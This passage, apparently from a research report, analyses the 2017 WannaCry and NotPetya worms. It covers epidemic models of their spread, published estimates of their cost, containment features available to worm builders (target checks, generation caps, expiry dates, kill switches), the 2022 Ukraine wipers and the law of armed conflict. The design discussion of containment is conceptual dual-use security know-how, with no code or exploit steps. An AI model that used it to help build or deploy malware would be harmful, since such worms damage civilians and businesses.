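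Knowing the threshold exactly would not have helped much in predicting how far WannaCry would spread on 12 May 2017. Vuong, Lee and Eun (2025), in *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks*, point out that thresholds describe the long run, when a cure is available to every machine. In the first hours of an attack, hardly anyone is cleaning machines, so almost any working worm is above the threshold. The important question then is how far it spreads before people respond.

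### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers have released both worms on small, isolated networks to see whether they behave as the equations predict. In *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, Nguyen, Alain and colleagues (2024) ran each experiment ten times on 50 virtual machines with unpatched Windows 7.

WannaCry infected all 50 machines in 14 minutes on average. New infections sped up for about 700 seconds and then slowed, roughly following an S-curve, but the total did not grow exponentially. The researchers suggested that 50 machines may be too few to show exponential growth. That is plausible, since going from 1 to 50 takes fewer than six doublings and the worm soon has few machines left to infect. Several copies also attacked the same machines at once, and some machines crashed and had to restart before the worm could infect them.

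NotPetya behaved differently. The first infected machine spent about three seconds on each possible address, waited about another five minutes, and only then began to attack. It took more than 20 minutes to infect a second machine. After that it infected one about every five seconds, and it had infected the whole network before any other copy was ready to attack. The number of infected machines grew linearly because only one machine was ever spreading the malware.

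Nguyen and colleagues also changed the network's settings so that the same 50 machines sat in a range of about 65,000 possible addresses instead of about 250. WannaCry's average time rose from 14 to 27 minutes. An outsider who knew the exact number of vulnerable machines but not this setting could have misjudged the worm's speed by a factor of about two.

The laboratory result for NotPetya would have been a poor guide to its seven-minute spread through Maersk. In the experiment, the passwords it took from the first machine did not work on the others, so it had to rely on exploits. At Maersk it used an administrator's stolen credentials, which a test network without realistic accounts leaves out.

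Chernikova and colleagues ran WannaCry on 51 virtual machines with 15 combinations of settings and tested which epidemic model best matched the results. In the simplest models, a machine can only be vulnerable, infected or recovered. The researchers added a dormant state for infected machines that stop attacking for a while and then resume, because the gaps between attacks varied widely. The model with the dormant state scored best in 14 of the 15 runs, on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

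This is decent evidence that infected machines attack in bursts, but weak evidence that the model could forecast an outbreak, because the researchers chose its parameters after seeing the data and each run infected only 5 to 10 machines. Runs this small also cannot show that WannaCry spread exponentially before the kill switch, although Halstead and Righetti cite the study as suggesting that it did.

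The small number of infections may also be partly due to measurement error. Chernikova's team counted a machine as infected when it began attacking others. Nguyen's team looked for the malware on each machine and found that it eventually infected all of them. They suggested that Chernikova's method misses infected machines that do not attack.

### Which machines have the patch

Knowing the share of patched machines is not enough for a forecast either, because some machines matter far more to a worm's spread than others. In *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022), Chernikova and colleagues simulated attacks on six networks reconstructed from a large retailer's recorded traffic. In one network, built from remote-login traffic, a strong attack infected 97 percent of the machines. When the researchers secured 50 well-chosen machines, or 0.08 percent of the total,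 the same attack infected only 1 percent.

So two companies could have almost identical patching records and suffer very different outcomes. But the simulation probably makes protection look easier than it is. It linked only machines that had exchanged traffic, while a worm can try connections that nobody has used. In a flat network, securing 50 machines would leave the others free to infect one another directly.

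The best machines to patch also depend on how long patching takes. Vuong and colleagues started from an equation like the S-curve's, but gave each machine its own probability of infection, which depends on its neighbours. If a patch works immediately, it should go to the machines next to the outbreak. If it takes time, the worm will have infected those machines before the patch is in place, so it is better to protect machines further away. The researchers cite an average of 38 days for organisations to patch critical flaws, although a temporary defence during an attack could be much quicker.

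They tested their method in simulations, including one on a Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people. With a long delay, three simpler ways of choosing whom to protect left almost the whole network infected. The new method saved 25 percent of the network when there were enough patches for a tenth of it, and 35 percent when there were enough for a fifth. But the defender in these simulations knew every connection, the infection rate and where the outbreak had started, all of which defenders would have to estimate during a real attack.

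### What somebody could know in advance

Before releasing WannaCry, its creators could have measured its search speed on a few test machines and found out which versions of Windows it could infect. The number of computers running those versions would have been a valid upper limit on its spread, but too high to be very useful. Halstead and Righetti's figure of 400 million is about 1,700 times the number of machines they say WannaCry infected before the kill switch. It also includes Windows XP machines, which mostly crashed instead of spreading the worm.

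A survey of the internet could have given a better estimate of how many machines were exposed to outside attack. If 594,000 of the 3.7 billion addresses had belonged to vulnerable machines, a check of a million random addresses would have found about 160 of them, enough to estimate the total to within roughly 16 percent. Even an error of that size could make a forecast three times too high or too low after ten doublings, and the survey would not have covered machines behind firewalls.

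For a single organisation, the model can give only a probability. If 230,000 infected machines each try one random address a second, an organisation with one exposed, vulnerable machine has about a 20 percent chance of infection in the next hour. With ten such machines, the chance is about 89 percent. Luck may be why some badly protected English hospital trusts escaped WannaCry.

The formula for random searching does not apply to NotPetya. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a study of ransomware outbreaks, attributes WannaCry's early growth mainly to differences in patching and to which machines it could reach, but NotPetya's spread to a trusted update and shared passwords. Even fully patched machines were therefore vulnerable to NotPetya. The attackers could have counted the companies that used M.E.Doc, but to predict which of them would lose their networks, they would have needed details that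 could change daily, such as which administrators were logged in to which machines.

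## Can the cost of a worm attack be forecast?

A forecast of a worm's cost can mean the loss from one particular release, the average yearly loss from all such attacks, or the most that a single attack could plausibly cost. The loss from a particular release is the hardest to forecast, and a tenfold error would be unsurprising. Any estimate of the yearly average rests on only two past attacks. Several worst-case estimates are around $100 billion, but none is a firm limit.

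### The cost of one release

The obvious way to forecast the cost of a worm attack is to multiply the number of infected machines by an average cost per machine. The number of machines is very uncertain before the worm is released, and the cost per machine varies just as much. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 attacks cost about $17,000 per machine for NotPetya and between $4,000 and $17,000 for WannaCry.

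One reason is that most of a company's loss comes from stopping work, which can happen long before its last computer fails. Halstead and Righetti suggest that a company may have to shut down once a worm has infected 10 percent of its systems. Suppose a company with 10,000 computers loses $1 million a day while it is shut, stays shut for ten days, and pays $350 to clean each infected machine. It loses $10.35 million if the worm infects 1,000 computers and $13.5 million if the worm infects all 10,000, so ten times as many infections raise the loss by only about 30 percent. The larger repair would probably take longer, but not ten times as long, because staff can reuse the same procedure.

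Losses can also rise faster than infections. In 2017, customers of NotPetya's victims had no measurable loss if they had at least five suppliers in the victim's industry. A worm that stopped all of those suppliers at once would remove that protection.

An accident in 2024 provides a check on such estimates. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to *CrowdStrike event to cost cyber insurers up to $1.5bn* (Wells, 2024). The crashes grounded planes and closed businesses. This was not a worm attack, but the cause and the approximate number of machines were clear within days. The update disabled about 13 times as many machines as Halstead and Righetti estimate NotPetya did, but it probably cost less.

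Estimates of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage differ. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, lost $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion of this, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The modelling company Cyence put the total at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion.

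Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower figure. His reasons are that the higher one would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, and that insurers told him the total loss was not far above the insured loss. The comparison with WannaCry is weak, because nobody has published the calculation behind the WannaCry figure he uses. Published estimates of the insured loss do not settle the matter either. Fortune (2024) reports ranges of $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the modelling company CyberCube. If Parametrix is right, insurers covered between 6 and 28 percent of the loss, which is quite possible.

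Dividing the two totals by 8.5 million devices gives a cost of $200 to $635 per machine. The upper figure could be too low, since Parametrix counted only the largest American companies. NotPetya's estimated cost per machine was at least 27 times as high. Much of the gap probably arises because NotPetya destroyed data, while the faulty update left files intact. A forecaster who knew exactly how many machines would fail could therefore still be badly wrong about the cost without knowing what would happen to their data.

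The cost of an attack is hard to forecast even when the victims are known. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* models how an outage in one industry reduces output in the industries that depend on it. The estimated loss from an attack on American hospitals ranges from $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, depending on how much of their work stops and how quickly they recover.

### Extrapolating from 2017

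Halstead and Righetti made three estimates of what worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost at the time. For the first, they used their projection for WannaCry without a kill switch or patches, in which 230,000 infections double every 1.2 hours, and assumed a constant cost of about $8,700 per machine.

| Extra hours of spread | Infected machines | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
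| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

The last row is impossible even on their own assumptions, because only 400 million machines were vulnerable. Infecting all of them would cost about $3.5 trillion. Even the S-curve's lower figure of 148 million machines for 12 hours would mean a cost of about $1.3 trillion. The assumed cost per machine affects the total more than the number of infections does. At $200 to $635 per machine, as in the CrowdStrike outage, the same 148 million infections would cost between $30 billion and $94 billion. That is probably too low for malware that encrypts files, but the trillion-dollar result depends heavily on assuming that every infection costs as much as the early ones.

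Their second estimate applies NotPetya's reported damage in Ukraine to the whole world. Ukraine's finance minister claimed the attack cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output, and the same share of world output would be $408 billion. The minister's figure is doubtful, and Ukraine was unusually exposed, since no accounting software is as common worldwide as M.E.Doc was there. But Ukrainian companies could buy replacement computers from abroad, while after a worldwide attack everyone would be competing for the same stock.

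The third estimate covers only the cost of replacing computers. Halstead and Righetti take the share of Ukrainian computers reportedly beyond repair, about 5 percent, and apply it to two billion computers worldwide. That gives 100 million computers, which they assume cost $500 each to replace. They report a total of $25 billion, but these inputs give $50 billion. Either figure understates total damage because it leaves out lost business.

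Halstead and Righetti do not believe the largest of these numbers. They expect defenders would have disconnected and patched machines as the outbreak continued, which makes losses above $200 billion less plausible. They also doubt figures above $100 billion because loss does not rise in proportion to infections, though they call this a subjective guess. An attacker could give defenders less time to react by programming the worm to spread quietly and start encrypting later, but such a worm would be harder to write.

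### The Bashe scenarios

Insurers have estimated worst-case losses by inventing an attack and adding up the costs. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, Lloyd's of London and other partners, takes this approach.

In the scenario, criminals send employees an email about a year-end bonus, with malware in the attachment. Once somebody opens it, the malware encrypts data across the company's network and emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books, and the criminals demand $700 per computer. Unlike WannaCry, the malware can enter a new company only if someone opens the attachment, but it then spreads inside the company by itself. In the mildest version of the scenario, it encrypts nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours.

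| | Mildest version | Middle version | Most severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices running a system it can attack | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of companies infected, depending on type | 1–9% | 2–16% | 3–21% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Machines encrypted | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Backups | Survive | Survive | Wiped |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
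| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Halstead and Righetti inferred the machine counts for the two worse versions. The other figures come from CyRiM.

The modellers scored 22 industries from 1 to 5 for vulnerability, based on past malware incidents and current defences. A company's size and its industry's score determined how likely it was to be infected, and the score also determined how far the malware spread inside it. In the most vulnerable industries, such as retail, 15 percent of infected companies had more than 40 percent of their machines encrypted. The modellers calculated the direct loss by multiplying each company's affected daily revenue by the length of the outage, up to 30 days, and adding ransoms and a cleaning cost of $350 per device.

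To estimate the indirect loss, they gave each industry a multiplier, which is the loss to other businesses for every dollar of direct loss. They calculated the multipliers from the World Input-Output Table, which records how much industries in different countries buy from one another. Overall, each $100 of direct loss adds about $44 of indirect loss.

Crosignani and colleagues estimated a much higher ratio for NotPetya, with customers losing four times as much as the infected companies. Using their ratio would raise the total for the mildest version from $85 billion to about $300 billion. The difference shows how strongly the total depends on a multiplier that CyRiM's modellers did not explain in detail. The higher total is not a better forecast, because the dollar estimate by Crosignani and colleagues is doubtful.

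Losses in the scenario also depend on which companies the worm reaches. Europe has more infected companies than the United States, but in the mildest version it loses $30 billion, compared with $46 billion for the United States. The United States has more very large companies, and in the model these earn more than 1,500 times as much per day as small ones.

The mildest version of the Bashe scenario costs about $2,800 per machine, at least four times as much as the CrowdStrike outage and about a sixth as much as NotPetya. A figure between the two is reasonable because the Bashe malware encrypts data and can stop work for a month. But the range between them is so wide that the model's estimates could still be several times too high or too low.

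### How firm is the ceiling?

Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. They treat the 2017 worst case as close to the most that is feasible now, because defences have improved. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. If one computer suddenly contacts thousands of others, the software may detect this even when the worm exploits a previously unknown flaw. A worm that avoided detection would have to be more complex than WannaCry or NotPetya.

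Neither end of the range is a firm limit. The upper end comes from the Bashe scenarios, but CyRiM states that even the most severe version, at $193 billion, is not an upper bound. The model also excludes government bodies and companies with fewer than 20 employees. A worm could also cost less than the lower end, since Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's cost at $1 billion to $4 billion. The range is best understood as a judgement about a worm that succeeds on a large scale.

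A more recent survey, published by the reinsurer Munich Re and CyberCube in July 2025, suggests much wider spread. Munich Re reports that most of the 93 cybersecurity specialists surveyed thought a severe malware event could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide, though only about 15 percent would be fully compromised. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* (Araullo, 2025) reports that the specialists saw no plausible scenario in which such an event affected more than half.

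If there are two billion computers in the world, a quarter of them is 500 million, about seven times as many as in Bashe's most severe scenario. At Bashe's cost per machine, the loss would be about $1.3 trillion. A loss of $150 billion would mean an average of $300 per machine, which is within the range for the CrowdStrike outage. For the specialists to be right as well as Halstead and Righetti, most of the infections would have to do little damage.

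The specialists gave opinions, and Munich Re used the survey because hard data on such events are scarce or nonexistent. Insurance Portal also quotes an admission that modellers lack real examples of extreme events such as systemic malware. Allianz Commercial (2026) asked more than 3,000 risk management experts about extreme events in the next five years, and 47 percent said a global internet outage caused by a cyberattack or technical failure was plausible. This survey is even less useful as a forecast than Munich Re's, because it measures how widely people worry about an outage but not its probability or cost.

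### The average yearly loss

A yearly average loss can be estimated without predicting any particular attack. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion each, WannaCry and NotPetya. From this they calculate a probability of about 13 percent a year through 2025. They estimate that the two attacks cost $1 billion and $10 billion, which puts the average loss on the order of $1 billion a year. Dividing the $11 billion total by 17 years gives about $650 million.

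Two attacks in 17 years allow only a very rough estimate of how often such attacks occur. If they occurred independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from one every 70 years to one every 2.4 years. But WannaCry and NotPetya were not independent, because they used the same leaked exploit and came 46 days apart. Counting them as one event widens the range to between one every 670 years and one every three years.

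The average is also sensitive to attacks that have not happened. Suppose a worm costing $150 billion comes once a century on average. It adds $1.5 billion a year to the expected loss, more than twice the yearly average of $650 million for WannaCry and NotPetya together. But 17 years of records would have an 84 percent chance of including no such attack.

Forecasts of worm damage can depend on how the question is asked. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, how much damage worms would cause in 2026 if AI improved no further. The median expert expected $15 billion and the median superforecaster $10 billion. But their answers about the probability of a single attack costing at least $10 billion implied expected losses of only $2.4 billion and $990 million, respectively.

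The higher figures include smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti still find them implausible. The figures are probably so high because respondents had to assign probabilities to ranges of damage extending to $10 trillion. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If damage in that range averaged $5 trillion, it alone would add $5 billion to the expected loss, and nobody has the evidence to tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance.

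Insurers' models have the same difficulty. CyberCube classed the CrowdStrike outage as a loss to expect once every two to six years, but said it could be the largest insured loss from a single event in the 20-year history of cyber insurance. If such losses came every six years on average, the chance of going 19 years without one would be about 3 percent. However, the market was much smaller for most of that time and had fewer policies to pay out on, so its history is weak evidence for or against the model. For an event expected once in 200 years, CyberCube's model estimates losses of up to 234 percent of annual premiums, or about $35 billion in a $15 billion market.

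### Have cyber catastrophes cost less than people feared?

The strongest case for expecting modest losses comes from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), which lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800 million each in 2025 dollars. Its figures add up to about $356 billion, compared with $320 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone.

The average event on Johansmeyer's list cost $14.8 billion, and none since 2009 has cost that much. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 percent of the total. He concludes that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes, and that governments should put more effort into recovering quickly from attacks than into trying to prevent every one.

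Johansmeyer also argues that the losses should stay limited because people can reverse much of the damage. After a hurricane, by contrast, he notes that repair crews have to reach tens of thousands of damaged sites, sometimes clearing debris first. Maersk's recovery supports his argument, since the company restored its global applications in 13 days and had no cranes or ships to rebuild. In Ukraine, however, about half of the computers that failed were beyond repair.

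If the estimates for the early worms are ten times too high, as Halstead and Righetti suspect, total losses were even smaller than he thinks, which would support his argument that economies can absorb them. But most of the decline he reports would disappear. His figures put yearly losses from 1998 to 2004 at about 29 times those from 2009 to 2025, and dividing the early losses by ten reduces that to about three times.

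His choices between conflicting estimates also make the decline steeper. He chose figures at or near the top of the published range for MyDoom, SoBig and Klez, all from the early 2000s, but at or near the bottom for CrowdStrike and MOVEit, a mass data theft in 2023. He had a sensible reason for the low MOVEit figure, since the high estimate assumed a fixed cost for every stolen record and implied implausible losses for some victims. Still, using the highest estimates for CrowdStrike and MOVEit would raise his total since 2009 from about $25 billion to $43 billion.

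Even a perfect list of past losses would leave out near misses. Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to the malware could have made both 2017 attacks much worse. WannaCry could have been written without a kill switch, NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to search the internet for victims, and either could have exploited a flaw that had no patch yet.

Given the near misses, the small losses in Johansmeyer's list are poor evidence of a ceiling. This does not show that a $100 billion worm is likely, since it is easy to imagine a worse version of any disaster. Better defences since 2017 would still limit a new worm, but its author could leave out the features of the code that gave WannaCry a kill switch and confined NotPetya to internal networks.

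## Can the builder of a worm limit where it goes?

A worm's builder can only partly limit it. Containment features can restrict which machines it harms, which ones it reaches and how long it runs. They fail when the code has a bug or the builder misjudges someone else's network, and they don't stop anyone from copying the exploit into a different worm.

*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys three decades of malware for features that future military malware could use to limit unintended harm. Three of the four researchers worked for the US Military Academy or US Cyber Command. The paper distinguishes passive controls, where the code acts on what it finds on a machine, from active controls, where a person outside the machine decides what the code does. Some malware combines the two, for example by using checks on a machine to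 determine whether to contact its operators.

Such controls are about as old as worms. The Morris worm of November 1988, one of the first large outbreaks, checked whether a machine was already infected so that copies would not pile up and slow the machine down. Its author, Robert Morris, made the worm skip this check one time in seven so that it would be harder to eradicate. A machine the worm reached another 70 times would collect about ten extra copies. Morris underestimated how fast the worm would spread, and it disrupted much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

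### Checking the target

A target check lets the payload run only on machines that match a description. The worm may still spread widely, but it should do no deliberate damage elsewhere.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Raymond and colleagues, it interfered with only two models of Siemens industrial controller, and only if they were connected to motor drives from either of two manufacturers. One model had to control at least 33 drives, and the other had to control six groups of 164. Stuxnet reached computers in several countries but did not interfere with equipment that failed to meet these conditions.

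Owners of infected computers elsewhere still had to find and remove the worm. In *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, Rowe estimated the collateral damage at $2.9 million. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be a small fraction of what NotPetya cost Merck alone.

A check this exact requires detailed intelligence and an unusual target. Few factories have the same arrangement of drives as Natanz, but a Ukrainian bank's Windows server looks much like a Danish bank's. The first version of Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, used a cruder check and avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or internet address. But a keyboard layout does not identify a computer's owner, and an internet address is an unreliable guide to its location. Small error rates also matter when a worm spreads widely. If a check wrongly matches one machine in 100,000 and the worm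 reaches ten million, it damages 100 machines by mistake.

Even a perfect check limits only the direct damage. Malware that wiped Maersk's servers and nothing else would still have stranded its customers' cargo. Attackers may not be able to see such dependencies from outside. For example, a foreign ministry's mail server might also handle email for the health ministry.

### Limiting the spread

A worm with local-only spread attacks only addresses on the internal network it is already in. This should confine it to the organisations where the attackers introduced it. The restriction fails if the network extends further than the attackers assumed, to a parent company abroad or a supplier with a permanent connection.

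Attackers can also limit how many new copies each copy makes, but this does not limit the total. If every copy makes *b* more, there are *b*^*g* new copies in generation *g*. Melissa, an email virus of 1999, sent itself to only 50 entries in each victim's address book, so its third generation could have had 125,000 copies. Even with a limit of three, the tenth generation could have 59,049.

To cap the total number of infections, the builder has to give each copy a countdown that falls by one with every generation. If each copy can make three more and the countdown allows three generations, the worm can infect at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 machines. The builder can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the network, but it does not limit the damage, because one of the 40 machines might be a server on which thousands of people depend. The cap also makes the worm less useful, since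 the attackers may not know whether 40 machines are enough to reach their target.

Built-in limits on a worm's spread can fail. Raymond and colleagues report that Stuxnet was meant to delete itself from a USB drive after three infections and from a computer after 21 days, but that neither limit worked. Its spread did so little harm because its check for the intended target did work.

### Making it stop

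An expiry date limits how long a worm can run. Stuxnet would not install itself after 24 June 2012, and Welchia, a 2003 worm, was programmed to stop on 1 January 2004. An expiry date does little against fast malware, since NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes. It is more useful against worms that linger. WannaCry variants were still attacking computers in late 2018, and an expiry date in June 2017 would have prevented this if nobody had removed it. Computers set to the wrong date could also keep an expired worm running.

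A kill switch lets somebody stop the worm during an outbreak. The operators of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, could send infected machines a module that erased it. A kill switch works only on copies that can receive the signal, and it does not repair damage already done. The worm also keeps spreading until somebody uses the switch. If infections double every 1.2 hours, as Halstead and Righetti assumed for WannaCry, and an operator takes six hours to notice a problem and respond, the number of victims may double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

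The strictest control is human approval, where the payload does nothing until a person orders it to run on a particular machine. Russian hackers used a similar method in the SolarWinds espionage operation, discovered in December 2020. They hid a backdoor in an update to widely used business software, much as NotPetya's creators had done with M.E.Doc, and gained access to thousands of organisations. According to *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021), they then sent a second backdoor to a select few of these organisations and disabled the first one at almost all the others without using it. NotPetya's creators had similar access and could have chosen their targets in the same way.

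The person giving approval can still make a mistake if they misunderstand the network. Approval also takes time and requires a connection to the infected machine, which defenders may notice or block. Stuxnet had to work largely on its own because the centrifuges at Natanz were not connected to the internet.

Attackers have another reason to leave such controls out. Raymond and colleagues warn that precise controls can reveal the intended target and give clues to who wrote the malware. If Iran had analysed Stuxnet before the centrifuges broke, it might have worked out the worm's purpose and tightened its defences.

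### How the 2017 worms compare

| Containment feature | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | None | None for country or owner, although the attackers could identify M.E.Doc's users |
| Local-only spread | No, it also searched the internet | Yes, but victims' internal networks crossed borders |
| Limit on generations | None known | None known |
| Expiry date | None known, and the 24-hour search limit started afresh with each copy | None known, though each machine restarted within about an hour |
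| Kill switch | A web address that an outsider registered | None that could stop every copy |
| Human approval | None after release | Possible before the malware entered a company, but not while it spread inside |

WannaCry had almost no deliberate containment. Its kill switch was probably unintended, and the builder could not count on it to limit the spread because an outsider had to find and activate it.

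NotPetya's main limit was a rule that kept it on internal networks. The rule had no bug that better programming could have fixed, but the internal networks of companies like Maersk extended around the world. If the attackers meant the rule to keep the malware in Ukraine, they were wrong about how companies connect their offices.

### Ukraine in 2022

NotPetya can be compared with the cyberattacks on Ukraine that accompanied Russia's invasion in February 2022, some of which may have come from the same organisation. *HermeticWiper malware attack (2022)*, an entry in the online legal guide of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, reports that Microsoft had moderate confidence in a link to a particular group. The US government identifies that group as Unit 74455, the Russian unit it also blames for NotPetya.

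HermeticWiper, malware that destroys data so that a computer cannot start, struck a few hours before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. ESET (2022) found it on hundreds of systems in at least five Ukrainian organisations. A worm that ESET named HermeticWizard had spread it through one network.

HermeticWizard collected the addresses recorded on a machine and contacted only the local ones. With an optional setting, it also searched the range of up to 254 addresses around each one. It started its copies on other machines without that setting, so they could still spread, but only to addresses already recorded on those machines.

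The worm may also have been poorly made. One of its two ways of spreading was to try eight usernames with three passwords, and ESET thought these 24 combinations were unlikely to work even in very poorly protected networks. Within a company like Maersk, the restriction to local addresses would not necessarily have kept the worm in one country, because a computer in another country can have a local address.

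In another organisation, the attackers had probably taken over a server that manages the network's computers, and they used its normal administration system to distribute the wiper. An attacker with that much control can choose the victims and doesn't need a worm.

Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) contrasts these attacks with NotPetya. By its account, Russia had been careful to confine its wipers to specific network domains (groups of centrally managed computers) inside Ukraine. But Symantec's *Ukraine* (2022) reports evidence of the wiper on machines in Lithuania, and the CCDCOE entry, citing Symantec, also reports activity in Latvia.

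In these cases, the attackers seem to have entered the foreign networks separately. Zero Day's *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* reports that the machines belonged to two contractors working with the Ukrainian government. SC Media cites Symantec evidence that one Lithuanian organisation may have been breached as early as 12 November 2021, more than a month before the earliest Ukrainian breach it describes. Microsoft's claim is wrong about the border, but probably right that the wiper did not spread out of control.

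It is less clear how much of this was restraint. Microsoft counted wiper attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and businesses. It also credits improved defences, including security software, which Microsoft itself sells. The attackers may have learned from NotPetya, or defenders may have stopped malware that would otherwise have spread further.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, shows that an attack can cause collateral damage without spreading itself. On 24 February 2022, hackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service through a misconfigured remote-access device. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they then sent commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

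Most of the affected customers seem to have been outside Ukraine, even though no worm was involved. Viasat counted several thousand in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The wind turbine maker Enercon told The Stack that it could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 turbines in central Europe. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* places all of these turbines in Germany and reports that the outage lasted several weeks.

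The damage stayed within one section of the satellite network, but that section served customers in many countries. A central management system makes it easier to choose victims, but the attackers either could not separate Ukrainian modems from the others or did not try to. NotPetya had crossed borders in a similar way, through networks that companies had not designed around an attacker's intended targets.

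### When somebody copies the exploit

The limits described so far are part of a particular program or operation, and anyone who takes an exploit from it can leave them out. Any restrictions the NSA had placed on its own use of EternalBlue did not apply to the people who built WannaCry and NotPetya.

Such theft is valuable because good exploits are scarce. Halstead and Righetti consider developing an exploit this powerful much harder than the other tasks in making a data-damaging worm. The Shadow Brokers released such an exploit for free. People can also remove limits from finished malware, as they did with WannaCry's kill switch.

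Attackers can make their malware harder to copy. Gauss, a spying program discovered in 2012, carried an encrypted payload and calculated the key from details of the infected machine, such as its installed software. The payload could therefore run only on a machine with the right details, and researchers had still not decrypted it when Raymond and colleagues wrote about it. This technique restricts the payload to its intended targets and makes it harder to copy, but it does not necessarily hide the exploit that gets the malware onto a machine, and it does not help if somebody leaks the original tools.

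An agency can also tell the software's maker about the flaw after using it, so that everyone can install a patch. But the agency then loses the exploit for future operations, and not everyone installs patches promptly, as both 2017 worms showed. Releasing a patch can also help attackers at first, because they can study it to find the flaw it repairs.

An operation can also leave behind access for others to use, and the original hackers can't control what later intruders do with it. In early 2021, hackers engaged in espionage put backdoors on hundreds of thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program. The White House later identified the hackers as Chinese government operatives. Adams and colleagues point out that the backdoors had easily guessed passwords written into them, which left tens of thousands of networks exposed to ransomware gangs.

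### What the law of armed conflict requires

During a war, attackers must distinguish between military and civilian targets. An attack is indiscriminate if they do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and most lawyers consider the main ones binding on all states.

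A worm may be lawful if, for example, it is released on an isolated military network, where it might harm only military computers. But the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and for a worm on connected networks, the estimate of civilian harm could be wrong by a factor of ten. An attacker who releases a worm without a usable estimate has no basis for claiming that the harm would be proportionate.

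States that have joined the treaty must also review whether new weapons are lawful. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a hypothetical case about such reviews, describes the definition of a cyber weapon as unsettled. A reviewer can examine a worm's code and its behaviour in tests, but cannot inspect every network it might enter.

These rules apply only to an "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying data or disabling a computer qualifies. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017), a guide by an international group of legal experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts thought data was not an object. Most accepted that a computer is damaged if restoring it requires new physical parts, but they disagreed about whether having to reinstall its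 operating system also counts as damage.

Governments also disagree about what counts as an attack. Israel has argued that it requires physical damage, while France considers it enough to stop a system from working, even temporarily.

Under the narrow view, malware could disable a hospital's computers during a war without being an attack, as long as nobody expected patients to be hurt. The Viasat modems would not count as damaged, because a factory reset could restore them. The broad view protects civilians much better and reflects how much people now depend on computers, but it could count minor interruptions as attacks unless states agree on a threshold.

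NotPetya came during the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2014, so there is a good argument that these rules applied to it. Whether it counts as an attack depends on the same dispute. If about half of the failed Ukrainian computers were beyond repair, it could count as one even on the narrow view.

If NotPetya was an attack, there are two legal objections to it. The Ukrainian sectors that the British government named as its main targets are largely civilian, and deliberately attacking civilian banks would have been unlawful even if the malware had stopped at the border. Its spread abroad through multinational companies adds the second objection, that the attackers used a method whose effects they could not limit.

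No international court has decided these questions. The American judges who ruled on Merck's claim were interpreting an insurance policy, not the law of war. CCDCOE's legal guide also treats the two Russian attacks, Viasat and NotPetya, differently. It links Viasat to hypothetical cases on weapons reviews and armed conflict, while Minárik links NotPetya to one on leaked government hacking tools.

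### What states promise

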